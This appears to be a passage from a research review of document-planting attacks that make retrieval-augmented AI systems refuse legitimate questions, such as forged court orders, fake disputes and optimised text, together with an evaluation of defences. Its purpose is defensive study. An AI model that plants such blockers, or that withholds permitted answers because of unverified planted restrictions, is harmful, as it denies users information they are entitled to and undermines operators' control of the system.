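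$$z_x = (a_x - \bar{a}_0) \cdot v$$

measures how far the input lies towards refusal. They rescaled the results for each model using 300 harmless instructions and 100 harmful requests, so that a score of zero marks the boundary between the two groups.

On Llama-3-8B, many prompts containing MutedRAG documents or the SafeRAG warning landed near or beyond the boundary. On more capable models, the prompts from these attacks and from optimised jamming moved towards the harmless side. A substantial share of the TabooRAG prompts crossed the boundary on all five models. This matches the success rates, as TabooRAG remained effective on newer models while the cruder attacks mostly lost their effect.

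The projections don't prove that the models refused because of a shared rule. The comparison included no RAG prompts without an attack, although the other attacks partly make up for this because they also came with retrieved documents. A bigger problem is that the boundary separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so a planted document about poisoned tea might fall on the harmful side because of its subject, even if the model isn't about to refuse. A stronger test would be to suppress the refusal direction and check whether the model then answers.

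For the second comparison, Li and colleagues kept the question, the blocker, the retrieval settings and the instructions the same and changed only the model. They used 200 questions with usable results for all nine models. To measure how often two models had the same outcome, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed share of questions on which the models agree, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. The mean over all pairs of models was 0.249. When the researchers randomly shuffled which questions each model had failed on, keeping the number of failures the same, 95% of the means fell between −0.020 and 0.023.

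If an attack blocked each of two models on 70% of questions and the failures were unrelated, the models would have the same outcome on 58 of every 100 questions (both would fail on 49 and both would answer 9). With a kappa of 0.249, they would match on about 68. That is clearly more than chance, but the models would still differ on nearly a third of the questions.

Models from different developers also tended to fail on the same questions. For each model, Li and colleagues scored every question by the share of models from other families that the blocker had stopped. They then used AUROC to measure how well this score separated the questions the model had failed from those it had answered. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen blocked question scores higher than a randomly chosen unblocked one, with ties counting as half. It averaged 0.803, where 0.5 is chance, and ranged from 0.630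 to 0.936 across the 27 combinations of model and dataset. How models from other companies reacted to a blocker was therefore a fairly good predictor of how the remaining model would react.

The overlap between models doesn't seem to come from a few alarming words that trigger all of them. The researchers trained a classifier on the words and word pairs in each question and blocker. Within each dataset and model, its average AUROC was 0.472, no better than chance, while a predictor that used the outcomes of the other eight models reached 0.791. With so few training examples, though, the classifier could easily have missed subtler patterns in the text.

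Retrieval can't be the whole explanation for why the models agree. It could contribute, because all nine would normally answer if the blocker never reached them. But the models' results also varied together in a separate analysis of 330 questions for which the retriever did return the blocker. After differences in the models' average success rates were removed, one pattern of shared variation stood out from chance. It accounted for 36.6% of the variation, and all nine models contributed to it in the same direction.

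The quality of the genuine documents is harder to rule out. All nine models worked with the same retrieved evidence, and if that evidence only weakly supported the answer, all of them might have been easier to block. The word classifier's input didn't include those documents. Some blockers may also have been more convincing than others. The statistics show that some pairs of question and document are harder for many models to resist. Shared refusal criteria would produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

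Researchers could test the explanation more directly by writing several blockers for the same question, each based on a different kind of risk, and checking whether the same ones work across models. In related work, Li and colleagues grouped successful blockers by whether they relied on physical harm, social bias or compliance with rules. Physical harm was more common on MS-MARCO, which has many how-to questions, and compliance was more common on HotpotQA, which asks more about particular people and things. On MS-MARCO, the mix was similar whichever model they attacked. This may be partly because Qwen3-32B wrote all the documents, and the researchers expected it to tend to use the same kind of risk for a given question.

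### Where more caution didn't mean more blocking

Safety training doesn't always make models easier to block, since most newer models ignore MutedRAG's harmful requests. When Li and colleagues switched to security-focused instructions, MutedRAG's success rate on NQ rose from 74.8% to 91.2% for Llama-3-8B but fell from 5.6% to 2.8% for GPT-5.2. Apparently, the extra caution made Llama-3-8B react more strongly to the planted request, while GPT-5.2 could still distinguish it from the user's request.

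The security-focused instructions had no consistent effect on TabooRAG either. The attack's success rate rose on four models and fell on five, and the average stayed at about 68 to 69%. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger safety instructions can make the attack more effective. That was true of some models, most clearly Llama-3-8B, but not of the group as a whole.

Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to block. In the first jamming study, the 13B versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna were somewhat harder to jam than the 7B versions. With blockers made for other models, Llama-3.1 405B failed on 2% to 7% of questions and Llama-3.1 70B on 0% to 5%. Shafran and colleagues suspect that the larger model failed more often because it had stronger safety training, but rates this low could easily differ by chance. TabooRAG blocked Qwen3.5-35B more often than Qwen3.5-9B on NQ and MS-MARCO,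 and slightly less often on HotpotQA.

### Safety training, instructions or trust

A blocked model may fail to answer for at least three reasons. Its safety training may cause it to withhold the answer, the operator may have instructed it to say "I don't know", or it may treat a false document as true.

Most of the evidence comes from tests whose prompt tells models when to say "I don't know", so some of what looks like a model's own caution may be the model following the operator's instruction. For TabooRAG, the instruction seems to affect mainly the wording, because nearly all the "I don't know" replies became explicit refusals when Li and colleagues removed it. There is no equally direct test for optimised jamming.

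The role of safety training is less certain. Zhang and colleagues attribute soft failures to it, but their three main target models were all trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. The researchers didn't compare these with versions of the same models that lacked safety training. Even without safety training, a model may hedge because its training data included many careful discussions of disputed facts.

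TabooRAG and DEJA both work partly because models trust retrieved text. Neither gives a model a reason to hold back unless it takes the false claims seriously. One of TabooRAG's tests suggests that a model may do so even when the documents contain few credible details. Li and colleagues removed the dates, file names and events that make the documents look credible, then ran them through a plausibility filter. Only 16 of 108 passed, but 12 of those 16 (75%) still blocked the answer. With the details left in, 104 passed and 81 of those (78%) blocked the answer. The 16 were presumably the most convincing of the stripped-down documents, so the result doesn't show that the details make no difference to the model.

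An experiment could separate the three causes by changing one at a time:

1. Fine-tune two copies of the same base model on the same general instructions, and add safety examples for only one of them.
2. Run each copy with and without the instruction to say "I don't know".
3. In each case, tell the model either that the operator has verified the documents or that they may contain false claims by outsiders.

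This gives eight versions of the system. Each would answer the same questions with clean documents, with a harmless extra document, with a TabooRAG document and with a DEJA document. The researchers would count answers, refusals, abstentions and hedged replies separately. They would also need some questions with genuine restrictions to identify models that resist TabooRAG only because they ignore every restriction.

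If safety training is essential, TabooRAG should fail on the copy without it, while DEJA might still work. If trust is essential, a warning about false claims should weaken both attacks on both copies. If the instruction to abstain is the main cause, removing it should bring back answers, not just change the wording of the refusals. The causes may also depend on each other. A court order in a planted passage should lead to a refusal only if the model treats the order as real and has been trained to comply with such orders, so removing either the trust or the safety training could be enough to stop TabooRAG.

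## What stops a blocker, and at what cost

A defence can act when a document enters the corpus, when the retriever selects documents for a question, or when the model writes its reply. Each option has drawbacks even when nobody is attacking, because filters reject some legitimate documents and extra checks take time and money. The benefit depends on the attack, since several methods that nearly eliminate optimised jamming have little effect on TabooRAG or DEJA.

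Li and colleagues ran the widest set of tests. The table gives the percentage of answerable questions that TabooRAG still blocked on GPT-5.2 with each defence in place.

| Defence | NQ | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 68.5 | 94.5 |
| Injection classifier on new uploads | 73.1 | 67.8 | 76.0 |
| Injection classifier on retrieved documents | 76.9 | 71.2 | 83.1 |
| Plausibility check on new uploads | 75.0 | 64.7 | 92.3 |
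| Fake-news check on new uploads | 53.7 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Rewording the question | 74.1 | 43.8 | 95.4 |
| Relevance check on retrieved documents | 71.3 | 66.7 | 78.5 |
| Second check of each refusal | 75.9 | 66.0 | 93.8 |

Rewording the question produced the largest improvement, 24.7 percentage points on MS-MARCO, but had almost no effect on the other two collections.

### Screening documents before they enter the corpus

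The simplest filter looks for text that doesn't read like normal language. It uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/16, the perplexity would be 16, as if the model were guessing among 16 equally likely tokens. The filter rejects any document above a chosen threshold.

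Perplexity filtering works well against optimised jamming. Using Llama-2 7B, Shafran and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 290.6 for about 680 of their blockers and 15.9 for 250 clean NQ documents. When a blocker was paired with a clean document, the blocker had the higher perplexity about 95% of the time. (They report this as an AUROC of 0.05 because they scored it in the opposite direction.) MutedRAG documents also stood out when Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with GPT-2. A plain order to refuse does not stand out, because it is an ordinary sentence.

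Perplexity filters mostly fail to stop fluent blockers. The perplexities of TabooRAG documents overlapped with those of clean text. Zhang and colleagues found that a DEJA document had a higher perplexity than a clean one in only 54.8% of pairs on NQ, where 50% is chance. The figure was 76.0% on HotpotQA and 19.7% on FiQA, so the planted financial documents in FiQA were usually more predictable than the clean ones. An operator could reverse the filter on FiQA and reject text with very low perplexity, but this would presumably also remove well-written clean documents.

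A perplexity filter strict enough to catch most blockers would probably reject a few clean documents too. In the DEJA test on NQ, clean documents had an average perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, so a few must have had perplexity as high as that of optimised blockers.

A second kind of filter looks for instructions. Li and colleagues used Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that detects prompt injection, to screen every upload before the system indexed it. Across all nine models and three collections, the average success rate of optimised jamming fell from 30.4% to 7.2%. The SafeRAG warning blocked about 95% of HotpotQA questions without the filter, and at most 7.2% on any model with it. MutedRAG's success rate on NQ with Llama-3-8B fell from 74.8% to 12.2%.

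The classifier caught the optimised text, which is a little surprising because the text contains no instruction. Perhaps the classifier has learned to flag random-looking strings because many jailbreaks contain them.

TabooRAG's average fell only from 66.2% to 62.1%. The strongest of the other attacks in each setting averaged 37.1% after screening. Most of TabooRAG's loss came from HotpotQA, where its average fell from about 73% to 64%. On the other two collections, it lost about two percentage points or less.

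Li and colleagues don't report how many honest uploads Prompt-Guard would reject, but judging by a separate test, it might reject some. They ran the classifier on all five retrieved documents just before the model answered, so that it could remove honest documents as well as planted ones. TabooRAG then blocked between 3 and 7 percentage points more questions on GPT-5.2 than when the classifier screened only uploads. On NQ and MS-MARCO, the system did slightly worse than with no filter. Li and colleagues suggest that the classifier sometimes removed useful evidence and left the blocker in place.

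The researchers also tried using two small classifiers to judge whether an upload looks credible. One estimates whether a document is a plausible web page or a fabrication, and the other was trained to tell fake news from real news. They set each classifier's threshold so that about 95% of clean passages would pass.

The plausibility check passed 96.3% of TabooRAG's NQ documents, slightly more than the share of honest documents it was set to pass, so it did not distinguish between the two. The fake-news check reduced blocking by roughly 20 percentage points on NQ and HotpotQA but by only about one point on MS-MARCO, possibly because TabooRAG's documents for that collection read less like news. If the fake-news check rejected 5% of honest documents, an operator who applied it to the 2.6 million documents in NQ would lose about 130,000.

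### Checking where a document came from

These filters check only a document's text. An invented court order can be written as well as a real one, so its wording may not reveal that it is false. The alternative is to check provenance, which is the record of who submitted a document, when, and where it originally came from.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that strict upload controls and provenance checks might make their attack less effective, but they didn't test this, so the argument for provenance is based only on how the attacks work. TabooRAG works only if the model treats an outsider's claim as a real restriction. An operator could store restrictions separately, accept them only from people entitled to impose them, such as the company's lawyers, and tell the model that a restriction described anywhere else is only a claim. A forum post about a court order would then give the model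 no reason to withhold a name unless somebody had confirmed the order.

Provenance would probably help less against DEJA. Its documents claim that sources disagree, and no single authority decides whether a film's location is in dispute. The operator could give less weight to documents from unknown contributors, but on a review site nearly every contributor is unknown. Strict limits on new accounts would exclude honest customers who write only one review. If the attacker is an employee with permission to add documents, the record will show a trusted source, though the operator can later use it to find out whom to ask about the document.

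### Rewording the question

A blocker prepared for one exact wording of a question may fail if the system rewords the question before searching. Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write five paraphrases of each of 50 NQ questions, and the success rate of optimised jamming fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the model and the type of refusal.

Failure to retrieve the blocker explains only part of the fall in its success rate. In 17 of the 18 settings, the blocker still reached the model for 59% to 79% of the paraphrases. In many of these cases, the optimised tokens had evidently stopped working, as they do after other small changes to the prompt.

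Rewording the question had less effect on documents that rely on meaning. DEJA's soft-failure rate with Llama-2 7B fell from 96.7% to 91.3% on NQ and from 85.1% to 83.9% on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, hard failures rose by more than soft failures fell, so the system answered slightly fewer questions. TabooRAG's large fall on MS-MARCO is an exception that Li and colleagues don't explain. Its documents were already harder to retrieve there than on the other collections, so rewording may have pushed more of them out of the top five.

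Even without an attack, paraphrasing a question can stop the system from answering it. This happened for 5% to 14% of the paraphrases in the tests by Shafran and colleagues, while 6% to 10% had the opposite effect. In one case, GPT-4-Turbo was supposed to paraphrase a question about why people celebrate the festival of Holi in Hindi, but it translated the question into Hindi instead. Llama-2 7B then misread it as a question about Passover. The extra model call also makes every reply slower and more expensive.

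Rewriting the documents instead of the question was even more effective against optimised text, because it replaces most of the random-looking tokens with normal language. The attack's success rate fell below 10% in every test. But a system would have to rewrite every document it receives, which is expensive and could introduce errors into honest ones. Shafran and colleagues consider this defence unrealistic. A user of a legal archive, for example, would want the original wording.

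### Retrieving more documents

An operator can try to outweigh a blocker by retrieving more documents. With optimised jamming, the attack's success rate was lower with ten documents than with three on both models that Shafran and colleagues tested. On Vicuna 7B, it fell from 72% with three documents to 39% with five and 26% with ten. The effect on Llama-2 7B was smaller and less steady, with rates of 60%, 66% and 51%. Longer prompts cost more, and some no longer fitted into these models' limited context once the system retrieved seven documents.

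Retrieving more documents made the fluent attacks slightly stronger. When Zhang and colleagues raised $k$ from 4 to 10 on NQ, DEJA's soft-failure rate rose from 85.6% to 92.2% on Mistral 7B and from 96.7% to 98.9% on Llama-2 7B. TabooRAG's success rate also generally rose as Li and colleagues increased $k$ from 1 to 10.

TabooRAG's rise probably comes from blockers that rank just too low to be retrieved at a smaller $k$. Optimised blockers gain little from a larger $k$ because over 97% of them already reach the top five. The extra genuine evidence seems to do little against an invented restriction, which blocked most answers on GPT-5.2 even when the prompt contained every document with the answer.

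Filtering or reranking the retrieved documents doesn't reliably help either. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score each document's relevance to the question and removed those that scored below 0.5 out of 1. This reduced TabooRAG's success rate by 16 percentage points on HotpotQA but by no more than five on the other collections. Reranking with Qwen3-Reranker lowered the success rate from 94.5% to 75.4% on HotpotQA but raised it from 76.3% to 89.8% on NQ, where the blocker then reached GPT-5.2 for 98.1% of the questions. A blocker has to be relevant to be retrieved, so a better test of relevance may select it more often.

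### Training models to ignore instructions in documents

StruQ and SecAlign train a model to resist prompt injection. Both put the operator's instructions and the retrieved data in separate, marked parts of the prompt, then fine-tune the model on examples in which the data contains a planted instruction. StruQ trains the model to give the right response anyway. SecAlign also trains it to make the attacker's desired response less likely.

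Shafran and colleagues tested both on 20 NQ questions that every system answered when not under attack. The table shows the percentage of questions that went unanswered when the attacker tried to make the system say it had too little information.

| Model and attack | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, optimised text | 60 | 80 | 15 |
| Llama 7B, explicit instruction | 45 | 60 | 5 |
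| Llama-3 8B, optimised text | 35 | 40 | 5 |
| Llama-3 8B, explicit instruction | 55 | 15 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B, optimised text | 35 | 50 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B, explicit instruction | 70 | 20 | 0 |

StruQ stopped many injected instructions on the two newer models, but not on the original Llama 7B, so Shafran and colleagues' claim that it defeats instruction injection is too strong for that model. Across all three types of refusal they tested, StruQ raised the success rate of optimised text in eight of nine comparisons.

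The test used only 20 questions, so a rise from 35% to 40% is a single question and means nothing. But safety refusals on Mistral rose from 25% to 65%, a difference of eight questions. Shafran and colleagues note that StruQ resists optimised attacks less well than simple ones. This explains why StruQ didn't stop the optimised text, but not why the text worked better with StruQ than without it.

SecAlign was much more effective, keeping both attacks at 20% or below for every model and type of refusal. But a model trained to disregard instructions in one part of its prompt may also disregard legitimate ones. Shafran and colleagues cite other researchers who found this problem, but didn't measure how SecAlign affects the quality of a RAG system's ordinary answers, which an operator would need to know before adopting it.

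Neither method was tested on fluent blockers like those of TabooRAG and DEJA. These contain no instruction for the model to ignore, so the training may have no effect on them. However, SecAlign also worked against optimised text, which has no explicit instruction either. It may make models less responsive to anything unusual in their documents, in which case a realistic court record would still work as a blocker because it wouldn't look unusual.

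### Checking a refusal before the user sees it

A system can also have a second model review each refusal. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the question, all the retrieved documents and the refusal, and asked whether the documents supported it. If they didn't, the system rejected the refusal and the attack counted as a failure.

This made almost no difference to TabooRAG. Its success rate on NQ fell from 76.3% to 75.9%, a difference of less than one question out of 108. The blocker contains the reason for the refusal, so a reviewer who reads the same documents will find the refusal well supported.

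The check might be more useful if the reviewer asked whether the support for a refusal comes from a single unverified source, rather than whether any document supports it. Its success would then depend on the quality of the provenance records. Even if the check identifies a bad refusal, the system still has to produce an answer, and the model may well refuse again if it gets the same five documents.

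### Answering from each document separately

In an ordinary RAG prompt, a blocker can change how the model treats all the other documents. A system can prevent this by asking the model to answer from each document separately and then combining the replies. RobustRAG, which Chong Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known version. One of its methods collects the keywords that recur across the replies and has the model write a final answer from them.

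Suppose a user asks which lake appears in a film, and the system retrieves five documents. Three name Bass Lake, one lists the cast, and one is a blocker claiming that a court has sealed the location. The model answers five times:

1. The three useful documents each produce the answer "Bass Lake".
2. The cast list produces "I don't know".
3. The blocker produces a refusal.

The system discards the replies that don't contain an answer and counts the rest. Bass Lake gets three votes, and no other answer gets any. The blocker has spoiled one reply out of five, whereas it might have spoiled the only reply if the documents had shared a prompt. If the fifth document were a DEJA document instead, the model might name Bass Lake and two other lakes in its reply. Bass Lake would then have four votes and the other lakes one each.

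More generally, let $g$ be the number of documents in the clean top five that are each enough to answer the question, and let $t$ be the number of matching replies that the system requires. In the worst case, the blocker takes the place of one of the useful documents, so the answer is safe from a single blocker if

$$g - 1 \geq t$$

In the example, all three useful documents were still in the top five after the attack. If the clean system had retrieved only those three, and the blocker had replaced one, two votes would remain, which is enough if $t$ is 2 but not if $t$ is 3.

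The choice of $t$ also affects how well the system resists planted falsehoods. If one reply is enough ($t = 1$), the system can answer from a single honest document, but a single planted false answer also counts and ties with it. Raising $t$ to 2 excludes both answers, so the question goes unanswered and an attacker who wanted to suppress the honest document still succeeds.

This is a serious limitation for corpora with few good sources. The attackers that Shafran and colleagues describe often want to hide a document like a court record or a complaint, and the collection may contain only one copy. A film's location, which many pages mention, is much easier to protect than a single customer's report of food poisoning.

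Questions that need several documents are another problem. Suppose a user asks where the director of a film was born. One document names the director, and another gives her birthplace without mentioning the film. Neither is enough on its own, so the model replies "I don't know" to both, and the system has no answer even without an attack. Many HotpotQA questions have this form. The system could let the model combine pairs of documents, but five documents make ten pairs, and four of those would include the blocker.

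A third limit is the computation required. With $k = 5$, the model has to write five replies and perhaps a sixth to combine them, although each prompt is shorter.

The system also needs a rule for refusals. If it ignores them, it will disclose the name even when the one document mentioning a court order is genuine, but if it lets any refusal decide the matter, one blocker is enough to suppress the answer. A reasonable compromise is to count the refusals. The model should refuse a dangerous question whichever document it receives, so when only one reply out of five is a refusal, the cause is probably in the document behind that reply, and a person can check it.

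Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG mainly to stop planted documents from producing wrong answers, and tested it against attacks of that kind. Shafran, Li, Zhang and their respective colleagues did not include it in the defence tests described above, so the expectation that it would work against a single blocker is based on its design. Testing this would require counting both the blocked answers it restores and the questions it leaves unanswered on a clean corpus, particularly on HotpotQA.

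### Noticing that a question is blocked

If a blocker gets through, the operator can still find it by looking for its effects. Most of the methods below are inferred from how the attacks behave, and the three studies did not test them as defences.

Asking the same test questions at regular intervals, which can reveal soft failures, should also reveal new refusals.

The weakness of this method is coverage, because an optimised blocker affects only the question it targets. Zhang and colleagues claim that a DEJA document often affects three to five related questions, but they base this on tests with paraphrases of the same question.

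If users ask about 10,000 different questions and an attacker has blocked ten of them, an operator who tests 200 at random has about an 18% chance of including at least one blocked question. The operator would do better to choose questions that somebody has a reason to suppress, such as those about complaints, safety violations and lawsuits.

Monitoring the overall refusal rate takes less work, but it will miss most attacks. If a system gives 1,000 replies a day and normally leaves 200 questions unanswered, that number will vary by chance by about 13 in either direction. Blocking a question that users ask ten times a day adds at most ten refusals, too few to stand out from the normal variation. The overall rate could reveal an attack on hundreds of questions, or one like *Phantom* that covers every question about a well-known brand.

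The change is easier to see if the operator looks at individual documents. The system can record which documents it retrieved for each question and whether it answered. If it retrieves a new document 12 times and fails to answer 11 of those times, the document is suspicious, provided that the system used to answer the same questions. Without that condition, a harmless document on a subject that the collection barely covers would look just as suspicious.

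An operator can also make this comparison before a new document goes live. A blocker has to resemble its target query, so the system can search its logs for the past questions closest to the document and answer each one with and without it. This should work against fluent documents as well as random-looking ones, since it measures the document's effect on the answer. It will miss blockers aimed at questions that nobody has asked before. If the system tries 20 questions per document and reuses its stored answers for the version without the document, a site that receives 10,000 reviews a day would need to generate 200,000 extra replies a day.

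When a particular question has gone unanswered, the system can look for the cause by asking it again with one document left out each time. With documents $d_1$ to $d_5$, it produces five new replies,

$$G(q, D \setminus \{d_i\}) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 5$$

where $D \setminus \{d_i\}$ is the retrieved set without document $i$. If the model answers only when $d_3$ is missing, then $d_3$ is what stopped it.

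A control experiment by Shafran and colleagues supports this idea. When the prompt contained only the four genuine documents, all three models answered at least 90% of the questions, so leaving out the blocker should usually bring the answer back. If the blocker's text was optimised, the test may point to several documents, because removing a genuine one also changes the prompt and can be enough to disrupt the attack.

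The system needs these extra replies only for questions it has failed to answer. In the first jamming study, clean systems left between 7 and 51 of every 100 questions unanswered, which would still mean 35 to 255 extra replies per 100 questions. An operator could reduce that number by re-running only questions that the system used to answer, or those for which it retrieved a recently added document.

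Leaving out one document at a time fails if the prompt contains two blockers, because one of them is always still there. BadRAG may have put several planted passages in the prompt at once. The system could also leave out pairs, which requires ten more replies for five documents, or leave out all documents from the same contributor or the same week.

The test also doesn't show whether the document responsible is a fake. As with a forged court order, the model would refuse when a genuine one is in the prompt and answer when it isn't. If the order were genuine and the system automatically sent the user the reply that contained an answer, it would disclose information the court had protected. For questions like these, it is safer to pass the document to a person who can check with the court, and to tell the user in the meantime that the answer is under review.
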